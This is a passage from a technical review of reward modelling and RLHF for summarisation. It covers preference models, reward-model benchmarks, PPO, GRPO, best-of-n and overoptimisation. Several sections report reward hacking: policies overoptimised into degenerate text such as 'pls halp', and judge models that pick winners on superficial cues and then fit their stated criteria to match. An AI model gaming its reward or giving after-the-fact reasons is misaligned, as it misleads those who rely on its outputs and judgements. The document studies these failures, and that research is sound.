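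More data does not solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices, one that followed Bradley-Terry and one that did not, with the same best-fitting scores for both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached those best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted preferences fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where Bradley-Terry held, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points where it did not.

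Even when the assumption holds, the choice of pairs affects how much a reward model can learn. If annotators compare summaries within two groups but never across them, the data don't determine how the groups relate. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. In their simulations, drawing extremely easy or extremely hard negatives reduced connectivity, and low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy. Good connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, because outputs with nearly equal scores are still hard to rank.

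They also trained four linear heads on fixed hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, each with 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2 per cent accuracy, and training on SHP gave 78.4 per cent. Two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave only 74.0 and 74.8 per cent. The test labels came from a stronger reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

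### Divided preferences

Readers can also disagree without their preferences forming a cycle. Suppose 60 per cent slightly prefer a short summary to a long one, while the other 40 per cent find the short one useless because it leaves out what they needed. The Bradley-Terry score is higher for the short summary by log 1.5, or 0.41, because the loss depends on how many people chose each summary, not on how much they cared. A system that maximised the average benefit to readers might well choose the long one. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that, when annotators' choices depend on something the data do not record, Bradley-Terry training amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives.

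*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators often disagree about which response in a pair is better. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements of each pair, annotators took opposite sides on overall quality in 45.6 per cent of examples. Some of this disagreement is surely error rather than a difference in taste. But annotators fully agreed on harmlessness in 87.1 per cent of examples, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it.

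Wang and colleagues' model replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. It draws 32 scores for each output, and a wide or divided spread suggests that people would disagree. On one benchmark of helpfulness, it gave the better response the higher average score in 80.8 per cent of pairs. When the researchers set aside the 30 per cent of pairs with the least certain predictions, accuracy on the rest rose to 88.1 per cent. This would be useful where a system can leave hard cases to a person.

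The benefit is smaller when the system must always choose an output. Penalising outputs with a wide spread of scores improved selection by less than 0.4 points in every test. Across five benchmarks, the model averaged 66.2, compared with 62.3 for a conventional model trained on the same data. But Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a single-score model of similar size trained on other data, averaged 76.9, which suggests that the training data matter more than the form of the score.

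### Benchmarks for reward models

A reward model's accuracy on comparisons from the same source as its training data is a poor guide to how it will perform on other data. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* to test this on 2,985 prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse response. The benchmark measures pairwise accuracy, so random guessing would average 50 per cent.

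Scores soon rose above 90 per cent, but better judgement explained only part of the rise. Some of the 80,000 pairs that the developer Skywork used for a leading series of reward models overlapped with the benchmark's prompts. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork removed 4,957 such pairs from its next release. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used for tuning.

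Newer benchmarks are harder. RM-Bench tests whether a model responds to the content of an answer rather than its style. In a November 2026 comparison, a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 93.8 on RewardBench but 67.3 on RM-Bench. It scored only 54.7 per cent on the mathematics part and 53.2 per cent on code, barely better than guessing, so difficulty with the subject probably lowered its score as much as any preference for style.

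*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs each prompt with one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 per cent. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts came from previously unreleased real conversations. The tests include staying on topic and following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A separate test, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores.

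Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The judges are language models that compare or rate the responses in words.

| Reward model | Type | Overall | Factual accuracy | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
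| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Single score | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 93.2 |

The model with the best overall score had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than some of the other models. In their own training experiments, Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models did better on average, but that results in mathematics depended largely on the starting model. In that subject, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama. Training for more than one pass helped in some cases, contrary to the usual advice.

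Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark predicts how well it works in practice. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests, and the results correlated with benchmark scores at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. When they tuned one language model with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similar improvements. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because their developers had built them from a different fine-tuned version of the language model's base model. Developers are therefore better off applying a leading reward model's training recipe to their own language model than using that reward model directly.

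These benchmarks also treat one response as better for everyone. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases that involve different preferences, and the best model picked the right response only 49.27 per cent of the time. *RMGAP* is more relevant to recommendation than the other benchmarks, although it covers chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

### Reward models that write out a judgement

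A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a verdict, typically listing criteria for the task and comparing the two outputs on each one. A developer can read the model's reasons, which a single number does not provide. But the reasons are useful only if they led to the verdict, and ordinary training does not ensure that they did.

In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate worked assessments, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded it for naming the right winner. They compared its judgements with reference assessments that another language model had drawn up from people's written feedback.

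| Training | Right winner (%) | Right judgement on single criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8 | 58.6 |
| Reward for the winner | 74.9 | 54.3 |
| Reward for the winner and each criterion, plus guidance on criteria | 76.7 | 65.8 |

Rewarding a model only for picking the right winner made its verdicts more accurate but its reasons less accurate. A model can earn the full reward by picking a winner on a superficial cue such as length and then filling in the criteria to match. To prevent this, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a second model judge the outputs on one criterion at a time, without seeing the verdict, and rewarded the first model for agreeing with it. They also used well-made lists of criteria to guide training. Without the second model's checks, accuracy on single criteria fell back to 56.5 per cent.

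Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, give a judge a library of resources that includes checklists, reference answers and a program for running code. The judge loads only what each case requires. For example, it can run a piece of code to check whether it works. They report that this method consistently outperforms ordinary judges at picking the best of several outputs and at supplying rewards for reinforcement learning.

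It is harder to say whether written judgements beat single scores. The 8-billion-parameter model of Chen, Zhao and colleagues scored 75.7 on RM-Bench, more than any model they compared it with. Their comparison left out Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which gives only a number and scored 82.6 in the table by Wang and colleagues. The general-purpose judges in both papers, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would perform. Single scores also take less computation, which favours them for large training runs. Ziegler and colleagues scored two million outputs while tuning one policy. A written judgement of each could run to hundreds of tokens, whereas a linear head needs only one pass through the text.

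## Tuning a summariser with reinforcement learning

Developers can use a reward model, which can score summaries but cannot write them, to improve a summariser in two ways. They can train the language model to write high-scoring summaries more often, or they can leave the model unchanged, generate several summaries with it and keep the highest-scoring one.

### The reward and its KL penalty

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. When it writes summary y for post x, its reward is:

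$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the summary, and β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose a summary scores 1.2 and the policy is 1,000 times as likely as the reference model to write it. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the penalty is 0.05 × log 1,000, or 0.35, which leaves a reward of 0.85.

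Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that, without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring summary for each post. The penalty therefore preserves some variety in the policy's output and keeps it close to text that the reward model can score reliably. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid.

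For a given reward model and β, the policy with the highest average reward has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each summary's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the summary's score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the reference model is equally likely to write two summaries with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the best policy is 2.2 times as likely to write the higher-scoring one when β is 1, about 3,000 times as likely when β is 0.1, and about 9 million times as likely when β is 0.05.

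Real training runs usually stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this using a sentiment classifier as the reward, which let them estimate the best possible result. After two million samples their policy was still clearly below it, though longer training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same β also ended at different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they set a target distance and adjusted β by up to 2 per cent after each batch to stay near it.

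The distance is the KL divergence, which is the log ratio averaged over the policy's own summaries. It was 18 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy of 2020, so the penalty lowered the score by 0.9 on average. This means the policy was about 66 million times as likely as the reference model to write a typical summary of its own, but for a 40-token summary that is a factor of only about 1.6 per token.

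### One update with PPO

Both teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for tasks such as controlling simulated robots. For a summariser, each token is an action. One update of the 1.3-billion-parameter model in 2020 went as follows:

1. The policy wrote summaries for a batch of 512 posts.
2. The reward model scored each finished summary. The score counted as a reward for the last token, and each token also carried its own share of the KL penalty. If the policy gave "cycling" a probability of 0.10 and the reference model gave it 0.05, the charge for that token was 0.05 × log 2, or 0.03.
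3. Another model, the value network, estimated at each token how much reward was still to come. The algorithm compared these estimates with the rewards that followed to work out each token's *advantage*, which is positive when things turned out better than expected.
4. The algorithm raised the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowered that of tokens with a negative one. It went through the batch four times, then discarded it, and the updated policy wrote the next batch.

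A full run used a million summaries, or about 1,950 batches. The value network is useful because a score of 1 may be good for a confusing post and poor for a simple one.

Going through the same batch several times saves computation, but the policy can move too far on the evidence of a few summaries. PPO limits this by *clipping*. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. The algorithm maximises the average of:

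$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and "cycling" had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no more benefit. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 brings no more benefit. When a probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the full loss, so training can still correct the mistake.

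Schulman and colleagues tested ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, worse than the random policy. The tests used tiny networks to control simulated robots, so the results support limiting updates in general more than any particular setting for language models.

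Clipping limits how far the policy moves during one batch, but many small moves in the same direction can still take it far from the reference model, so the KL penalty in the reward is still necessary.

PPO also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 experiment with open models and described more than 20 such details. For example, the reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the special token that ends a summary. If the policy reaches the length limit without producing that token, the summary has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave it a fixed reward of −1. This also teaches the policy to finish within the limit.

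### GRPO: comparing summaries of the same post

PPO needs four models during training: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. The value network is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the reward model gives no score until the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same input, and the average score of the group takes the place of the value network's estimate:

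$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here G is the size of the group, and every token in output i gets the same advantage. The table gives the advantages for two groups of four summaries.

| Summary | Scores, group 1 | Advantage | Scores, group 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.44 | 1.01 | −0.45 |
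| D | −0.5 | −1.25 | 1.00 | −1.34 |

Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scores for each post. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. The summaries in group 2 have almost equal scores, yet their advantages are about as large as those in group 1. If the small differences in score are noise, the summariser is trained to fit that noise.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, so that it doesn't affect the advantages. For each token it uses the estimate q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. For "cycling", q is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. Unlike the log ratio in PPO's reward, this estimate is never negative for any token, but the two are equal on average.

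*DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because each output's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. Generating the extra samples therefore uses some of the memory saved by omitting the value network.

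### Best-of-n: choosing without tuning

In best-of-n sampling, the fine-tuned model writes n summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This is pointwise reranking of the model's own outputs, and it is the only method here in which the reward model directly determines what the user sees. Only the order of the scores matters, so their scale and zero point have no effect.

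Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO. When the two reached the same average reward-model score, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but PPO had moved further from the supervised model. The distance for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512.

Best-of-n is a good way to test a reward model because it requires no training and has few settings to get wrong. However, it takes more computation each time it is used. With n at 64, the system writes and scores 64 summaries to show one, whereas a tuned policy writes only one. Best-of-n also cannot produce a summary that the original model would almost never write.

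### 2019: a model that copied

Ziegler and colleagues tuned a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Around 5,000 comparisons were enough to change its style, but for summarisation they collected 60,000 labels for each of two datasets: Reddit posts, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers preferred the model's mostly copied news summaries to the human-written references in 84 per cent of cases, and they also preferred its Reddit summaries to the references. However, they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the tuned model's summary in 55 per cent of Reddit cases and 60 per cent of news cases.

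The tuned model copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the post 28.3 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent when the post opened with a greeting or a filler such as "so". The untuned model skipped these words too, so this is not evidence that the reward model had learned to reward good openings.

Copying had the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset. On Reddit posts, 26 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 from a supervised model and 11 from a model trained with supervision and then PPO. On news, the figures were 29, 19 and 20. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined sentences wrongly. Labellers also preferred the copying model to the supervised-then-PPO model in 80 per cent of Reddit cases.

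The choice of comparisons also mattered. In 64 per cent of Reddit cases, labellers preferred the model that had received new comparisons throughout training to one whose comparisons covered only the original model's outputs. A reward model trained only on the old summaries has to extrapolate to score the new ones. But the results were noisy. Labellers preferred the model trained with 60,000 labels to the one trained with 30,000 in only 40 per cent of Reddit cases, so the figures don't show how many labels a summariser needs.

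### 2020: better than the references

Stiennon and colleagues changed several things at once, using larger models, training their labellers carefully and starting PPO from a model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. They released 64,832 comparisons. Their results show what tuning did for models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, but can't be used to judge how well today's models summarise.

Labellers preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large. The figure for the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model was about 70 per cent. Labellers gave the highest rating, 7 out of 7, to 45 per cent of that model's summaries, compared with 20 per cent of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23 per cent of those by the Reddit users. The largest improvement was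 in coverage, the amount of important information that a summary includes.

The tuned models covered more partly because they wrote longer summaries. To isolate the effect of length, the team fitted a model that predicted labellers' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. With the lengths set equal, it predicted that labellers would still prefer the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references about 65 per cent of the time. Length accounted for about a third of the tuned model's lead over the supervised model.

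Copying does not explain the rest, because the tuned model copied slightly less than the supervised model. By a measure based on pairs of adjacent words, 46.0 per cent of its text overlapped with the post, compared with 48.9 per cent for the supervised model. Copying the opening sentences of a post also did poorly with the 2020 labellers, which suggests that the 2019 labellers preferred it on Reddit because of how they had worked. Still, as the earlier team warned, when the final judges come from the same workforce as the people who trained the reward model, a high win rate shows that the policy has learned that workforce's standard, which may differ from other readers'.

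### From Reddit posts to news

Roughly two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, so news articles were a demanding test of whether tuning had taught the models to summarise in general. The team ran the tuned models on CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training, and labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average quality |
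|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, tuned on Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 (11B), supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The tuned model's summaries were nearly as good as those of a model of the same size trained on news, though little more than half as long. At similar lengths, it nearly matched T5, a larger Google model. This is good evidence that the model learned more from the comparisons than the habits of Reddit users.

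But matching the news references is a low standard, since copying an article's first three sentences beat them. Length explains much of that advantage, but the team estimated that the copied sentences would still score 5.68 if they were as short as the references. The team then looked at 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The 2019 labellers' preference for copied news sentences was therefore more reasonable than it first looked.

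The team also tested whether a learned reward was better than ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. They used best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, picking one by either ROUGE or a reward model. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries less, and quality began to fall sooner. Optimising too strongly for the reward model also made summaries worse eventually.

### The missing comparison with demonstrations

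Tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. The supervised models had no such investment and were trained to imitate whatever summaries Reddit users had written, good or bad. The gap between 61 and 43 per cent might therefore be due to better data as much as to a better method. A fair test would have been to pay the same labellers to write summaries for an equal number of hours and train a supervised model on those, but Stiennon and colleagues considered this too expensive.

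In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding comparisons improves a summariser more than adding written summaries. The same labellers wrote summaries of short book passages and compared summaries generated by a 6-billion-parameter model. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. A model tuned on 10,000 of each was significantly better than a supervised model trained on 20,000 written summaries.

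A comparison took a third as long as writing a summary, so the mixed data also needed only about two thirds of the labellers' time. The 2020 result was therefore probably not due to spending alone. This also suggests that developers should first collect enough good examples to train a competent model, then switch to comparisons. The test covered one model size and one kind of passage, so the point at which to switch could be different for other sizes or passages.

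### Summarising whole books

Wu and colleagues mainly aimed to summarise novels, which are too long for labellers to read for every judgement. Their GPT-3 models could also process only 2,048 tokens at once. They split each book into passages and had the model summarise each one. They then joined the summaries and had the model summarise those, repeating this until one summary remained. At each level, labellers compared summaries while seeing only the text that the model had seen. They were asked how good a summary was for its length, which reduced the reward for longer summaries. The researchers estimated that judging whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per comparison.

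For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries. The best model had 175 billion parameters. Just over 5 per cent of its summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15 per cent scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Reinforcement learning improved the largest model significantly over supervised training, and improved the 6-billion-parameter model less.

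Splitting the book caused some errors. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, summarised it as a marriage proposal. Each later summary builds on the mistake. Labellers comparing summaries at one level cannot correct this, because they see the same limited text. Further training at the higher levels did not solve the problem either. A model trained on only the first part of each book did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last model the team trained on the whole process was noticeably worse than the one before.

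### Newer tests on the same Reddit posts

Researchers still use the Reddit comparisons. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed the full public release, which is now much larger than the original set. After some exclusions, 92,842 comparisons remained for training and 84,625 for validation. The summaries come from 81 sources, including people and many versions of the models.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, rather than the human judges used in 2020, to compare their models' summaries with the references. It preferred the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly 80 per cent of the time. That is higher than the human figure from 2020, but because the judges are different, it does not show that the summaries were better. The larger reward models also agreed with GPT-3.5 more often, which may explain part of the improvement with size. Training remained unreliable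 at the smallest size, where two runs earned high rewards for summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred less than 20 per cent of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) compared several methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 judging their summaries against the original Reddit ones. The supervised model's summaries beat these references 48.5 per cent of the time. PPO raised this to 57.3 per cent and best-of-n to 58.3 per cent, which fits the earlier finding that the two give similar quality. DPO, which trains on the comparisons directly, reached 61.2 per cent, and the paper's new method reached 68.1 per cent. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method well than its rivals, so the order of the older methods is probably more informative than the size of the new method's lead. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) used the same model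 size, judge and references. This setup keeps experiments cheap, but it means that much of the recent evidence comes from small models and from references that people had already found easy to beat in 2020.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) directly compares human and model judges on writing tasks other than summarisation. The majority of four language models preferred the tuned policy in 63.3 per cent of cases and the original in 13.3 per cent. The majority of human annotators preferred the tuned policy in 50.7 per cent and the original in 8.7 per cent. The results differ mostly because the human annotators had more ties. Where there was a winner, the tuned policy won 83 per cent of the time with the models and 85 per cent with the people. The test was small and the annotators were not experts, but it gives some support to using model judges to find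 out which of two policies is better, though not how much better.

### Rewards without a preference model

Several newer summarisers use GRPO with rewards that do not come from human comparisons. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards a summary for covering the topics of its source documents and for being a suitable length. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on news and US legislative bills, balancing several rewards, and evaluates it mainly with UniEval, an automatic measure of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Such rewards are easy to compute and inspect, but they are only as good as the chosen measures, which is why researchers originally replaced ROUGE with human judgements.

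Other researchers reward a summary for being useful in a later task. This makes sense for AI agents, which summarise their own long histories so they can continue working. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of an agent's history and has a language model reconstruct them from the summary. A judge checks how much of the hidden text the model recovered and how much of its reconstruction was correct. The reward also penalises length, because otherwise a summary that copied nearly everything would score highest.

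*MaxIM* (2026) trains a model that updates its summary at each step of a task. An early omission can cause a failure much later, so the method passes rewards from later steps back to the earlier summaries. At first it also rewards the quality of each summary, but it phases this out during training until it rewards only success at the task. The method doesn't need anyone to judge which summary reads better, and a summary that works well for an agent may be unpleasant for a person to read.

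The same approach can be applied to recommendation. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write user profiles from users' activity and other information, and rewards profiles that help another model rank items or predict what the user will do. All three rewards it tested rose during training, but they produced different profiles. When the reward was the probability that the other model assigned to the correct answer, the summariser wrote mostly about the user's recent activities and left out much of the other information, because including it changed the prediction only slightly and so barely increased the reward.

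## How optimising too hard against a reward model makes outputs worse

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it inevitably scores some outputs too highly. These errors do little harm when the reward model scores a few ordinary summaries. But tuning and best-of-n sampling both search for high-scoring outputs, so they find overrated ones as well as good ones. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

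### The 2020 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tuned several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

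The team published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 18 for their final policy of the same size. For a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overoptimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of different posts used the same odd phrases, and many ended with "pls halp", but they still gave the rough gist of each post.

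A separate test suggests where the pleas for help came from. The team took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers were not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the version with the question higher about 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for a model with 6.7 billion. Many of the Reddit posts do ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned to associate such endings with good summaries.

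### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two sources of error. The simpler one is noise. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. When the search selects for high scores, the share of the improvement that is real is:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

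If the two variances are equal, quality rises by 1 point for every 2-point rise in the score. The score overstates the improvement, but more optimisation still raises quality, so this kind of noise cannot explain why quality falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Tuning then pushes the policy to write answers so long that the extra words no longer help. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the error as decision-dependent, because optimisation changes which outputs the reward model scores.

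### Replacing the human with a gold model

Tracing the whole rise and fall in output quality with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

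One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are erratic, and the gold model's scores may not match a person's judgement.

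Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and set the initial policy's average gold score to 0. The fitted forms are:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that improvement.

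Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The peak is therefore at d = e^(α/β − 1), and substituting this back gives a height of β times that distance. (Gao and colleagues label a plot of predicted maximum scores with α/2β, which is the location of the best-of-n peak, not its height.)

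This illustration uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence | n required | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | **1.25** | 1.04 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.29 |
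| 7.39 | 54.6 | – | – | **1.48** |
| 15 | 225 | – | – | 0.88 |
| 20 | 400 | – | – | 0.02 |

In this example, best-of-n output quality peaks at about 1,400 samples, and drawing 22,000 makes the chosen output slightly worse. Few systems could draw enough samples to lose the whole gain, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, so if training continues, the policy can go far past the peak and lose almost all of its gain.

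The table does not compare the two methods at equal amounts of optimisation, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, as in the 2020 tests. Gao and colleagues found the methods much more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

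### What moved the peak, and what did not

Overoptimisation was milder with larger reward models. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all the reward models, while β fell steadily as they got larger. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak. In the example above, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the peak from 1.48 to 1.86.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, the reward models barely beat guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

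In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not make the problem worse. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the usual safeguard, and found that the gold score at a given divergence stayed the same. The penalty raised the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Its effect on quality was the same as stopping training earlier. They warn that this could depend on their training settings, but it suggests that a KL penalty limits how far a policy diverges without improving its quality at a given divergence.

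The gold model's labels define quality in all these experiments, so the results cannot show what happens when annotators' choices differ from what people really want, as when labellers in 2019 rewarded copying. The gold and proxy models were also built on GPT-3, so they may share errors that a human judge would notice.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

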